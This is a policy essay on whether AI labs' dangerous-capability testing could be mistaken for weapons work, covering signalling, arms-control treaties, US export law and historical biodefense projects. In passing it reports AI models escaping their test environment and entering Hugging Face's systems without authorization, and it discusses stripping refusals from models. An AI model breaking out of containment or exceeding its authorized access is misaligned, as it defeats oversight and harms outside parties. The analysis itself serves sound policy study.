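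Installment costs are costs the lab keeps bearing in the future. It might host outside monitors every year, or run its models on chips that let others check how it uses them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such hardware could in some cases let states verify that their AI systems do not threaten one another, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that hold up against someone determined to cheat. Keeping a valuable model off the market also costs a lab money every month, but it is weak reassurance because a weapons developer would keep its best model off the market too.

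Reducible costs, the last kind, are paid up front but can be recovered through later behavior. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but lower the cost of a war if the state fights one. A lab could put money in escrow with a neutral body and get it back if inspectors found nothing amiss. CSET suggests investing in models whose inner workings people can interpret, and a lab might recoup that investment through easier audits. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. That is encouraging, but the bomb shelters signal a willingness to fight, and the result may not carry over to signals of peaceful intent.

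In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are especially skeptical of sunk and installment costs. They consider an extreme case in which the United States might gain AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. A country planning to exploit that advantage would have even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm than a peaceful country would, so it would gladly pay for reassuring gestures and then attack. The stakes are much lower for a lab's tests, but the same logic applies. A covert program with a government budget can pay for almost anything, but it has much to lose from being found out. The most informative signals are therefore those that would risk exposing such a program, even if they cost an honest lab very little money.

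Some of the most persuasive signals may also be unplanned. Anthropic became the first American company to be labeled a supply chain risk because of its dispute with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web. Anthropic was not trying to impress Beijing, so the episode is harder to dismiss as staged. However, CSET warns that several signals sent at once can contradict each other, and the NSA's reported use of Mythos weakens this one.

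### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab's tests conceal a weapons purpose. The rule is:

*Chance of a weapons purpose, given the evidence = (10% × how often offensive labs do this) ÷ (10% × how often offensive labs do this + 90% × how often defensive labs do this)*

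Suppose there are 1,000 labs, of which 100 are offensive and 900 defensive. Suppose also that 95% of the defensive labs and 80% of the offensive ones would publish a report on their tests, while 70% of the defensive labs but only 10% of the offensive ones would accept intrusive access by outsiders.

| What the lab does | Defensive labs that do it | Offensive labs that do it | Chance that such a lab is offensive |
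|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a report | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| Publishes nothing | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| Accepts intrusive access | 630 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Refuses intrusive access | 270 | 90 | 25% |

Each row starts from the same 10%. Publishing a report barely helps, because an offensive lab would find it almost as easy to write one. Publishing nothing is rather damaging, so publishing mostly avoids suspicion rather than earning trust. Accepting access helps far more, since a defensive lab is seven times as likely as an offensive one to do it. The amount a lab spends on the report or the visit matters only if it affects which labs would be willing to do it.

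The bottom row shows that 270 of the 360 labs that refuse inspection are defensive. They may be protecting trade secrets or their customers' data, but from outside they look the same as the 90 offensive labs, so an observer is right to raise the estimated chance that a refusing lab is offensive to 25%. Refusal would be stronger evidence of offensive work if access became customary. If 95% of defensive labs accepted inspection, a lab that refused would have a 67% chance of being offensive. If only 10% accepted, the same share as among offensive labs, a refusal would not change the observer's estimate. Defensive labs therefore have a strong interest in inspection rules that protect commercial secrets well enough for them to accept.

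The example also shows how these signals can fail. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate that the lab is offensive would still be at 12.5% after it accepted access, which may be too high for a defense ministry. Offensive labs could also learn to hide their work from visitors. If 40% of them then accepted access instead of 10%, an observer who started at 10% would drop only to about 6%. Accepting access is therefore a credible signal only when visitors could find a weapons program if there were one.

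### Good intentions do not remove the capability

Even if an observer is fully convinced that a lab means well, the lab still has the instructions and tools its testers developed to get the most out of a model, perhaps a version without safeguards, and a record of which dangerous tasks the model can do. Together these are a latent capability, which a peaceful owner could turn to harmful use or someone else could take over. The usual signals of intent don't reduce this capability.

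Intentions can also change. Jervis noted that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even if Moscow trusted the American government of the day, it had no guarantee about later ones. A lab can offer even less assurance than a government, because it can lose control of its own work. The June order against Anthropic's models showed that Washington can decide overnight who may use them, and a government that can restrict access might also demand access. Years earlier, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

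Scholars of nuclear weapons say a state is "hedging" when it builds up civilian technology partly to keep the option of a bomb. Paxton, in the Bertherat collection, knows of no evidence that any state has deliberately done this with biology, but suggests that a military could partly outsource its hedging by tracking private research that it might one day weaponize. If so, an AI lab that tests thoroughly and keeps good records could contribute to a government's weapons option without knowing it.

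Most of the danger comes from the model rather than the tests, and the model exists whether or not anyone tests it. A government that seized an untested model could hire people to test it. Earlier elicitation would save them time and show them where to look. Destroying the results would not remove the ability permanently. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Even announcing that a model can do something dangerous may encourage others to try.

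A more direct approach is to make the harmful use impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A developer could keep dangerous abilities out of its models, or train the models to refuse harmful requests from anyone, including the developer's own government. Neither method is reliable today. Dangerous abilities tend to arrive along with general skill, so the developer would have to suppress them deliberately, and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo its training to refuse. A rival would also want proof that no hidden model existed, which might mean tracking much of a country's computing power. The restrictions might also stop the models from helping with useful science.

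### Why transparency is necessary but not sufficient

The main argument for openness is that states that know little about a rival's biological research may assume the worst. Some have started weapons programs because they thought an enemy already had one. Bertherat and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary to reduce this danger but not sufficient. There must also be a way to get answers about puzzling disclosures, and someone able to investigate serious accusations and act on the results. Otherwise, a hostile government can present the most alarming details as proof. It also matters who reports the findings, because a government that regards the West as an adversary is unlikely to be persuaded by a Western group.

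Bansak separates transparency about capabilities from transparency about intent, and warns that being open about capabilities can increase tension when they would be useful for weapons. For a lab, transparency about intent would include who ordered the work, who oversees it and what happens to the results. This information is harder to document than capabilities, and a dishonest lab could fake some of it.

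Chandré Gould, who investigated apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological weapons program, replied to Bansak that voluntary openness comes mostly from states that feel secure and respect the ban, which are not the dangerous ones. The same is likely true of labs. Gould wanted additional measures, including international protection for whistleblowers, because defectors and intelligence had supplied most of what outsiders knew about banned programs. Letting employees safely report hidden weapons projects is a real threat to a lab that has one, but almost none to other labs.

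Reassurance doesn't have to make a rival certain. Patell and Guest point out that governments are usually unsure what an adversary could do and what it wants, and that moderate reassurance may be enough to keep them from drastic action. Temporary reassurance may also be enough if the rival expects to catch up.

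## Where do treaties and export laws draw the line?

International treaties restrict biological and chemical work mainly based on its purpose, so most evaluations of dangerous capabilities are lawful if the labs are telling the truth about why they run them. No comparable treaty exists for hacking tools. American export law instead depends largely on what the information is and who receives it, and it can penalize a lab for explaining its tests to a foreign expert.

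### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. In Article I, each member state promises "never in any circumstances" to do these things, which rules out exceptions for war or retaliation. The promise binds governments directly and AI companies only indirectly, because Article IV requires members to prevent the same conduct on their territory. The United States does this through a criminal statute that applies a test of purpose similar to the treaty's to private persons.

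Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items it bans. The list does not include research. A 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the negotiators left that out. The treaty also does not define where research ends and development begins. Testing what information a model can provide is closer to research than to development, though a state could start a weapons program with the same questions.

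The first class of banned items is "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The last few words make it irrelevant whether a person or an AI model designed the agent. Members have since agreed that this class includes artificially created or altered agents and their components. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, therefore thinks that using AI doesn't affect whether the treaty applies.

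The ban covers such agents only if their types and quantities have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rule, called the general purpose criterion, is used instead of a fixed list of forbidden germs. A hospital laboratory may keep a little anthrax to check a diagnostic test, but that use would not justify keeping a tonne. "Prophylactic" covers medical work such as vaccines. "Protective" covers masks, detectors and decontamination, but not a stockpile meant to deter an enemy.

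The second class is "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A bomb or a sprayer could qualify.

### Does the ban reach text and model weights?

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention information. A question set, a genetic design or a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is not an agent, a toxin or equipment for using one. This is true of the weights even if testers have removed the model's refusals, so the most natural reading is that the treaty does not ban keeping a model without safeguards.

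Such files could still be evidence of a violation. If a government collected designs to make a weapon, that work would be part of developing the agent. Article III also forbids members to help any other state acquire one.

Researchers disagree about whether the treaty should cover more. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) defends the present definition because an AI-designed weapon would still use a biological agent in the end. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) would add "digital systems, computer code" to the second class, mainly to cover attacks such as hacking a DNA synthesizer so that it prints a toxin's genes. The proposed wording still requires a hostile purpose, so it would probably not cover an honest evaluation. But it would give accusers a new argument against a lab that had deliberately prepared a model to give its best help with a pathogen.

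Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have disagreed even about which physical things it covers. When Cuba accused the United States in the 1990s of spreading a crop pest from the air, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty does not cover insects.

### Three evaluations under Article I

A written question set such as the Virology Capabilities Test falls outside Article I because writing or running it doesn't require holding a biological agent. The attack plans that participants wrote for Amazon's study also fall outside it, even though they would look alarming to an outsider.

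Active Site's laboratory trial involved a biological agent, because the treaty's wording covers more than germs that cause disease. The trial easily passes the test of purpose, since its stand-in virus is harmless and the organizers can explain why they needed it. A suspicious state might worry more about any skills the 153 novices gained, but the treaty does not regulate skills.

The difficult case would be a lab that synthesized a pathogen its model had designed, to see whether the design worked. None of the evaluations described so far did this, but it is scientifically tempting. The type of agent would then count heavily against the lab. A small amount of a known pathogen, made to test a vaccine, could have a protective justification. A new and worse pathogen made only to evaluate a model would be much harder to defend, because the threat would not exist until the lab created it. The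 BWC has no inspectorate that could rule on such a case.

Bijl and colleagues propose that outsiders judge a facility's conduct rather than try to prove its intent. Their framework rates facilities from Tier 1 (compliant) to Tier 4 (suggesting deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence), based on scores for technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. An AI lab with careful managers might still score badly on transparency if it hid protocols or refused audits, which count as warning signs. Averaging the four scores is a weakness, because a facility with three perfect scores and one Tier 4 would average 1.75, which looks fairly harmless. For suspected weapons work, the worst score should probably count for more.

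### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also has a general purpose criterion. It treats any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic under the treaty if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whether or not the treaty lists it. The treaty would cover any of the lethal compounds that a drug-discovery AI once proposed if someone made it, but a list of those compounds is not a chemical weapon.

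The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for purposes that include industry, medicine, research and work "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons. A military may therefore make a small amount of nerve agent to test its masks. Article X confirms that members may develop means of protection and requires them to report each year on their national protective programs.

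The CWC also limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, for all permitted purposes combined. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it. Protective work is not exempt and must take place in a facility that the government has approved and declared. An AI company that made a few grams of sarin to check its model's instructions would thus face less paperwork if it called the work research rather than protection, even though the scrutiny applied to protective work might reassure a foreign government.

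Chemical question sets fall outside the CWC's definition of a weapon, just as biological ones fall outside the BWC's. A trial in which novices made a harmless stand-in would be ordinary chemistry if it used no weapon precursors, or used them only in quantities that fit a peaceful use. But the CWC forbids members to assist "anyone", in any way, with prohibited activity, so a government that passed a lab's transcripts to a chemical weapons program would break the treaty even if it supplied no chemicals. The CWC has inspectors, but they inspect chemical sites rather than AI transcripts.

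### Cyber operations

No treaty bans states from making or holding hacking tools. Governments rely instead on norms, which they have agreed to but are not legally bound to follow. In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for peacetime. UN members endorsed them again by consensus in 2021. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. They should also try to stop malicious tools from spreading and encourage people to report software flaws.

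The norms mostly concern how states behave, so a lab can build an attack for a test without violating them. The infrastructure norm covers activity that intentionally damages a system or impairs its operation, but it does not clearly cover quietly gaining access for later use, which was part of what China protested in March 2026.

Criminal law comes closer to a purpose test. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires members to punish people who make or distribute hacking tools in order to commit crimes, but exempts authorized testing and the protection of computer systems. A lab whose model attacks the lab's own practice machines fits the exemption. The lab's authorization covers only those machines, however, and Hugging Face had not authorized OpenAI's escaped models to enter its systems. Whether anyone committed a crime in such a case would depend partly on intent. The United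 States has joined the convention, but China and Russia have not.

### How export law catches safety tests

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American labs could break export law by testing their own models in good faith, even if nothing leaves the country. Two sets of regulations apply, and both cover information as well as goods.

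| | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) |
| **What they control** | Items with both civilian and military uses, and the knowledge needed to make them | Military items, including agents modified for military purposes, and the related technical data |
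| **Possible example from a test** | A model's instructions for producing ricin | A method for weaponizing anthrax |
| **Sharing with allied nationals** | Often needs no license for citizens of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons | Needs authorization, even for British, Canadian and Australian citizens |

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American who shows a controlled transcript to a Canadian colleague in Manhattan has exported it to Canada. Many AI lab employees and leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. A first license can take a month or more, while labs often try to finish an evaluation in a few weeks.

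Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public, but a lab's confidential test results generally do not qualify. Even a model trained only on public text can combine facts in a way nobody has published. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with straightforward questions. Every model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one category of military equipment, though the testers did not build anything to check the answers. The article warns that models used inside a lab are a particular risk because they may lack the safeguards of the public versions. If a foreign employee gets a controlled answer from such a model, the lab may have made an illegal export.

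Americans anywhere in the world also need authorization to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry that this counts as such a service. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, since measuring a danger is different from building a weapon, but BIS had issued no guidance to settle the question.

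CSET argues that the EAR's "catch-all" rules can address some AI threats. For more than 30 years, these rules have restricted exports of any American technology when the exporter knows it would help a weapons program. Bloomfield and colleagues also credit export law with encouraging tests. A company that might be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to check beforehand whether the model can do so.

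They want the agencies to confirm in writing that genuine evaluations do not violate the ban on assisting weapons design, and to review license requests by guaranteed deadlines. They also propose a safe harbor, a narrow exception that would let approved organizations work with foreign specialists without a separate license each time. The organizations might have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and undergo periodic audits, and the specialists might have to come from listed low-risk countries.

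### OpenAI's request and the agencies' response

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a similar request in a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025 (Lehane, 2025). The company asked for general authorizations from BIS and DDTC for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirmation that companies do not need them. Vetted staff could then run the tests without a lengthy licensing process.

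Other parts of the letter would make a foreign reader more suspicious. Lehane also proposed a "Classified Stargate", secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. He asked the government to exempt from public-records requests the sensitive technical data that companies share with its AI testing center. Each proposal has an ordinary explanation, but including both in the same letter connects safety testing with secrecy and military customers.

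There is no public sign that either agency has since granted the general authorization or created the safe harbor, though they may have licensed individual companies privately. Delays have probably worsened. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS was relatively inactive from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, processed licenses more slowly, and engaged less with the public.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models extended export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before asserted that an AI model itself was a controlled item. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. On June 26,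 before lifting the order, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commerce Department had this power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because someone who sends a model a question never sees its weights or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If Commerce again treated remote access to a model as an export, a foreign institute that tested an American model remotely could need a license.

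In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened controls on advanced chips and overseas data centers. It also formally withdrew a Biden-era rule, never enforced, that would have controlled model weights. The new restrictions address access to computing power, not the problem OpenAI raised.

### What a lab may show a foreign expert

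Export law obstructs the disclosures that would most reassure a rival. A British biologist can often see EAR-controlled results without a license, but Britain does not fear American models as weapons. China does not belong to the Australia Group, and the State Department's policy is to deny ITAR exports to China. A lab might face prosecution if it let a Chinese specialist read its most sensitive transcripts to judge what the tests were for.

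The proposed safe harbor would help labs hire Canadians and Europeans but do little to reassure Beijing. Limiting it to low-risk countries is a sensible precaution against leaks, but would almost certainly exclude Chinese experts. The US government would also review the records, and that might strengthen Chinese suspicions that the tests serve Washington.

The law also makes a refusal harder to interpret. If it bars both defensive and offensive labs from admitting Chinese experts, Beijing cannot tell from a refusal which kind of lab it is dealing with, and a defensive lab cannot show that it is defensive by granting access.

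Labs can still disclose a good deal about purpose. Export controls on technology cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They would not normally cover the name of the agency that commissioned a test, the budget or the list of people who received the results. For laboratory work, the amount of material the lab held would also normally fall outside these controls, and the general purpose criterion depends partly on that amount.

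## What happened when biodefense programs were suspected of being weapons programs?

Governments have studied biological attacks to defend against them since at least the Second World War, and outsiders have often suspected that this research was a cover for weapons programs. The best-documented case is American. On September 4, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects that mimicked the main steps a state or a terrorist would take to create a biological arsenal.

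The news was surprising partly because American biodefense had been fairly open. President Nixon ended the country's offensive program in 1969, and for about two decades afterward the Army kept its biodefense work unclassified. Foreign scientists worked in its main laboratory, which published around 100 papers a year in the 1980s (Okutani, 2007, *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*). Army policy prohibited developing a more virulent strain of a pathogen under any circumstances. During the 1990s, parts of the government began doing biodefense work in secret. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) suggests that they were reacting to what inspectors found in Iraq, what Soviet defectors disclosed, and a Japanese cult's attempted biological attacks.

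### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed bomblets, small bombs that release germs in a fine mist. When its spies could not find one, the agency built a replica without a fuse. Battelle, a defense contractor, filled the replica with harmless bacteria and tested how well it spread them in different atmospheric conditions.

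In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts anyone could buy. It made two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, Enemark writes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. Officials wanted to know whether a terrorist could build such a plant unnoticed. They apparently also wanted to learn whether small plants leave telltale signs, Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

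Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The Russian vaccine had failed to protect hamsters against it. American officials asked Moscow for a sample, never got one, and decided to make a gram or less themselves to test the vaccine they were giving to soldiers. Enemark writes as if the agency had already made the strain, but in September 2001 the Pentagon said work would not start until lawyers and Congress had been consulted.

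### Did the projects break the treaty?

A spokesperson said at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that "all of the work is consistent with U.S. treaty obligations." Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had reached the same conclusion about Clear Vision while it was under way, because its purpose was defensive. After the tests ended, government experts argued about it again without agreeing, and one official objected that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb."

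The objection rests on Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows germs for protective purposes but has no matching exception for weapons and delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use. Enemark points out that someone might use a rifle to stir paint, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, the CIA's good intentions were irrelevant. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, has explained that the negotiators deliberately worded the weapons provision more strictly so that a country could not build every component of a weapon and call it defense.

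American law does have such an exception for delivery systems with protective or other peaceful purposes, which may explain why officials sincerely thought Clear Vision was legal. The missing fuse also helps their case a little, though Rosenberg notes that someone must have set the bomblet off somehow to test it. Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told the New York Times that the research, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal." The critics' reading fits the treaty's text better, but Leonard's view makes it hard to call the work a clear violation.

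The other two projects are easier to defend. Bacchus made a small amount of a harmless germ, although a strict reader could still object to the equipment. Jefferson was the closest to ordinary biodefense, because the strain already existed and the Pentagon wanted to test a vaccine against it.

### What the declarations left out

None of the three projects appeared in the yearly biodefense declarations that the United States gave to other treaty members. Tucker argues in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the omission damaged Washington's credibility, because it had long presented its declarations as a model for others. The Bush administration's explanation made matters worse because it seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department and not the CIA. That reading would let any country hide a program by moving it to another agency, and it would not excuse omitting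 the Pentagon's own factory.

The White House did not know the full extent of the work either. The Pentagon had not told it about the Nevada factory, and nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. A government that loses track of its own laboratories cannot describe them accurately to others, even if it wants to. Bansak makes this general point using the example of the Soviet Union in its last years.

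Foreign governments said little in public. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it much easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefense, and that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country that did the same. According to Rosenberg, American allies said privately that they would have protested openly if not for the September 11 attacks, so the muted reaction doesn't show that the projects did little harm.

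Exposure also made further accusations easier to believe. Rosenberg relays a claim that the Army had made hundreds of bomblets in an earlier project at its Edgewood base in Maryland. The claim rests on one unnamed source, but it did not seem far-fetched after three other secret projects had come to light.

### Does defense need this kind of research?

Threat characterization is research that studies or recreates a weapon threat in order to prepare for it. The U.S. government expanded this research after 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security set up a center for it, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In February 2004, the center's deputy director, George Korch, summarized the planned work in a slide presentation as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse," a list that a weapons program could also have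 used.

Milton Leitenberg, Richard Spertzel and the treaty negotiator James Leonard responded with a commentary, *Biodefense crossing the line* (2004). It noted that the official link to Korch's slides had stopped working that spring, though copies still circulated. Removing the slides was probably a very poor way to avoid suspicion, if that was the aim.

The main argument for threat characterization is that defenders otherwise have to guess. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, observe that intelligence about biological threats is often unclear or late, while advances in biology keep adding to the list of possible dangers. Money for vaccines and detectors is limited, so defenders need laboratory data to work out which dangers are real. In an example Okutani gives, NBACC discovered a threat to the American water supply that could be fixed by changing standards,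 such as temperature settings. It told the Department of Agriculture, which revised the standards without publicizing the reason.

Tucker thought that such research would do more harm than good. Terrorists' biological work was crude, so advanced research would prepare the country for attacks they could not carry out. Scientists who invent a hypothetical germ also tend to assume that an enemy would approach the problem as they do (mirror-imaging). Because a germ can be modified in so many ways, they would probably prepare for the wrong modification. A trusted insider could also smuggle the new germ out in a small vial, and rivals who saw the work as offensive might start similar programs.

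The US government's treatment of China supports Tucker's point about rivals. In 2005, the State Department assessed that China kept some elements of an offensive program, and noted that Chinese military scientists had published studies of how bacteria survive in the air. NBACC planned similar studies, which the US government regarded as defensive, but it treated China's as a warning sign even though the Chinese scientists had published theirs.

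The two sides disagree most about inventing new threats, but even there their positions are fairly close. An NBACC official said that the center would not make germs more dangerous just to see what would happen, but might recreate a more dangerous germ if it had solid information that someone else had already made one. Tucker would have allowed tests of drugs and vaccines against engineered germs that other countries had made, if the president approved each case.

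They also disagree about who should check the work. Petro and Carus wanted strict rules to keep the work legal. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) describes the system that Homeland Security set up, in which a compliance office separate from the research offices reviewed every NBACC project before it began, and senior department officials settled doubtful cases. Critics objected that the department was still judging itself. Their objection is reasonable given Clear Vision, a project that government lawyers approved although other officials thought it was illegal.

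### How similar is this to testing an AI model?

Threat characterization and dangerous-capability evaluations follow much the same steps.

| Step | Threat characterization | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose a threat** | Start from intelligence or a scientific paper, such as the Russian anthrax study | Write a scenario, such as a science graduate who wants to make a known weapon |
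| **Obtain the dangerous thing** | Copy it if nobody can buy it, as the CIA did with the bomblet | Take the company's own model, often in a version without safeguards |
| **Make the test safer** | Leave out the fuse and use harmless bacteria | Use written questions, a harmless virus or practice computers |
| **Measure the danger** | See how well the bomblet spreads its contents | Use tools and repeated attempts to draw out the model's best performance |
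| **Act on the result** | Improve vaccines, detectors or safety standards | Add filters, retrain the model or restrict access |

The analogy is weakest at the second step. The United States had no bomblet until the CIA built one, whereas a lab's model exists whether or not anyone tests it. The analogy is stronger when testers remove a model's refusals or train it to be better at causing harm, which is closer to breeding a more dangerous germ.

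Mirror-imaging is also less of a problem for AI labs. A biodefense scientist has to guess what a foreign laboratory might make, but an AI lab can test the same model an attacker would use. The lab still has to guess who the attacker is and how skilled they are. If a test finds a dangerous capability, the lab can change the model, while a biodefense center may have to wait years for a new vaccine.

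Imitation is also less worrying for model evaluations. Other countries that copied American evaluations would mostly learn about their own models, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did in 2025, whereas copying the plan to make vaccine-resistant anthrax would create more of it.

Leaks, however, are less of a concern for biodefense programs than for AI labs. A vial holds a limited amount of material and takes skill to use, whereas someone who steals a model without safeguards can copy it indefinitely and share it with people who have no training.

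### Suspicion at home and in Moscow

In Boston, some residents suspected that a new maximum-containment laboratory at Boston University would do illegal weapons research. Officials presented it as a center for work on infectious diseases and biodefense, and held public meetings about its safety. But the university had already been slow to report a possibly lethal exposure at another of its laboratories, and in 2007 the National Research Council judged a federal risk analysis of the new building "not sound and credible." Neither failure involved weapons, but both gave residents a reason to doubt the university's other statements. An AI lab that hides ordinary mistakes could lose trust in the same way.

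The Soviet Union made a far more serious misjudgment. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States destroyed its stockpile, and about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. The country had given up a great deal to signal that its program was over. But Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of it and thought the Americans were just hiding their program better. That belief may have helped keep the Soviet program going, but we can't tell from Alibek's account how much it mattered, because Soviet generals and scientists also had careers to protect.

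Bansak argues that such suspicions come from hostile political relations as well as from a rival's technical capabilities. This helps explain why Moscow remained suspicious after the Americans destroyed their weapons. The Soviets also had no way to check that the Americans had nothing left.

### Russia's accusations about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons program in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had paid for work there through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also built the Nevada factory. The stated aims were to secure dangerous germs and improve disease detection.

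Russia took the accusation through the treaty's procedures. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another about problems, and at Russia's request they met in Geneva in August and September 2022. It was the second formal meeting of its kind, after one in 1997 on Cuba's claim about a crop pest. The members did not reach a consensus, and Russia then asked the United Nations Security Council to set up an investigation. On November 2, Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The abstentions are hard to interpret, because a government may abstain because it disbelieves the accusation or simply to avoid a quarrel.

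Much of Russia's evidence consisted of public documents. Russia cited an American patent for a drone that would release mosquitoes, but a patent shows only that someone claimed an invention. It also cited a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry. The agreement was meant to keep dangerous germs from people who would misuse them, but an accuser could use it because it mentioned the Pentagon and pathogens together.

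Almost any honest description of this work can be read in the same way. *Toward the Development of a Sustainable Scientific Research Culture in Azerbaijan (2011–2015)*, by Aliyeva, Flanagan and colleagues (2016), describes a similar American program there, whose goals included gathering collections of dangerous pathogens into central repositories and teaching local scientists to do research on them. The purpose was to prevent theft and catch outbreaks early, but a propagandist could present the same goals as those of a weapons program.

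Rosenberg thought that suspicions about threat assessment would largely disappear if governments declared their projects and let inspectors in. That seems too hopeful when an accuser doesn't want to be convinced. Openness still helps with everyone else, because undecided governments can read the whole agreement and see what the accuser left out. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, judge that world opinion outside Russia and its allies largely rejected Russia's claims. No one can know how much of this was due to the published documents and how much to general distrust of Russia after the invasion.

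Secrecy would not have protected the United States either. Leonard had warned in 2001 that when a secret program comes out, others ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and judge it as harshly as they can. He also thought that marginal treaty violations rarely become major issues unless some country has its own reasons to raise them. Russia had such reasons in 2022, and a hidden project like Clear Vision would have given it better material than a patent.

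### Does suspicion lead states to build weapons?

Critics of secret biodefense often predict an arms race. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, has warned of "a very real biological arms race" as countries react to what they suspect others are doing. Bertherat and colleagues write in their essay collection that some states started weapons programs because they believed an enemy already had one.

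Cross and Carus do not think the historical record supports such confidence. They count only about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and no more than ten at any one time. In most cases, outsiders do not know why the program began. Poland's program in the 1930s may have been a response to a suspected Soviet one or preparation for covert attacks on an occupying army. Scientific advisers often pushed for these weapons with only vague ideas about their military use.

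The American program shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In 1942, a committee of scientists advised that defense required knowledge of offense. American officials assumed that Germany was ahead, but it turned out to have no biological weapons program. Mistaken suspicion may have led the United States to arm, though Cross and Carus think officials used the poor intelligence to justify a program they already wanted. Okutani's history partly supports them, since scientists talked a skeptical military into the work. After the war, many of those scientists wanted to end the program or limit it to medical defense, but the military kept it going. By 1969, the country had an arsenal but few usable medical defenses against the germs in it.

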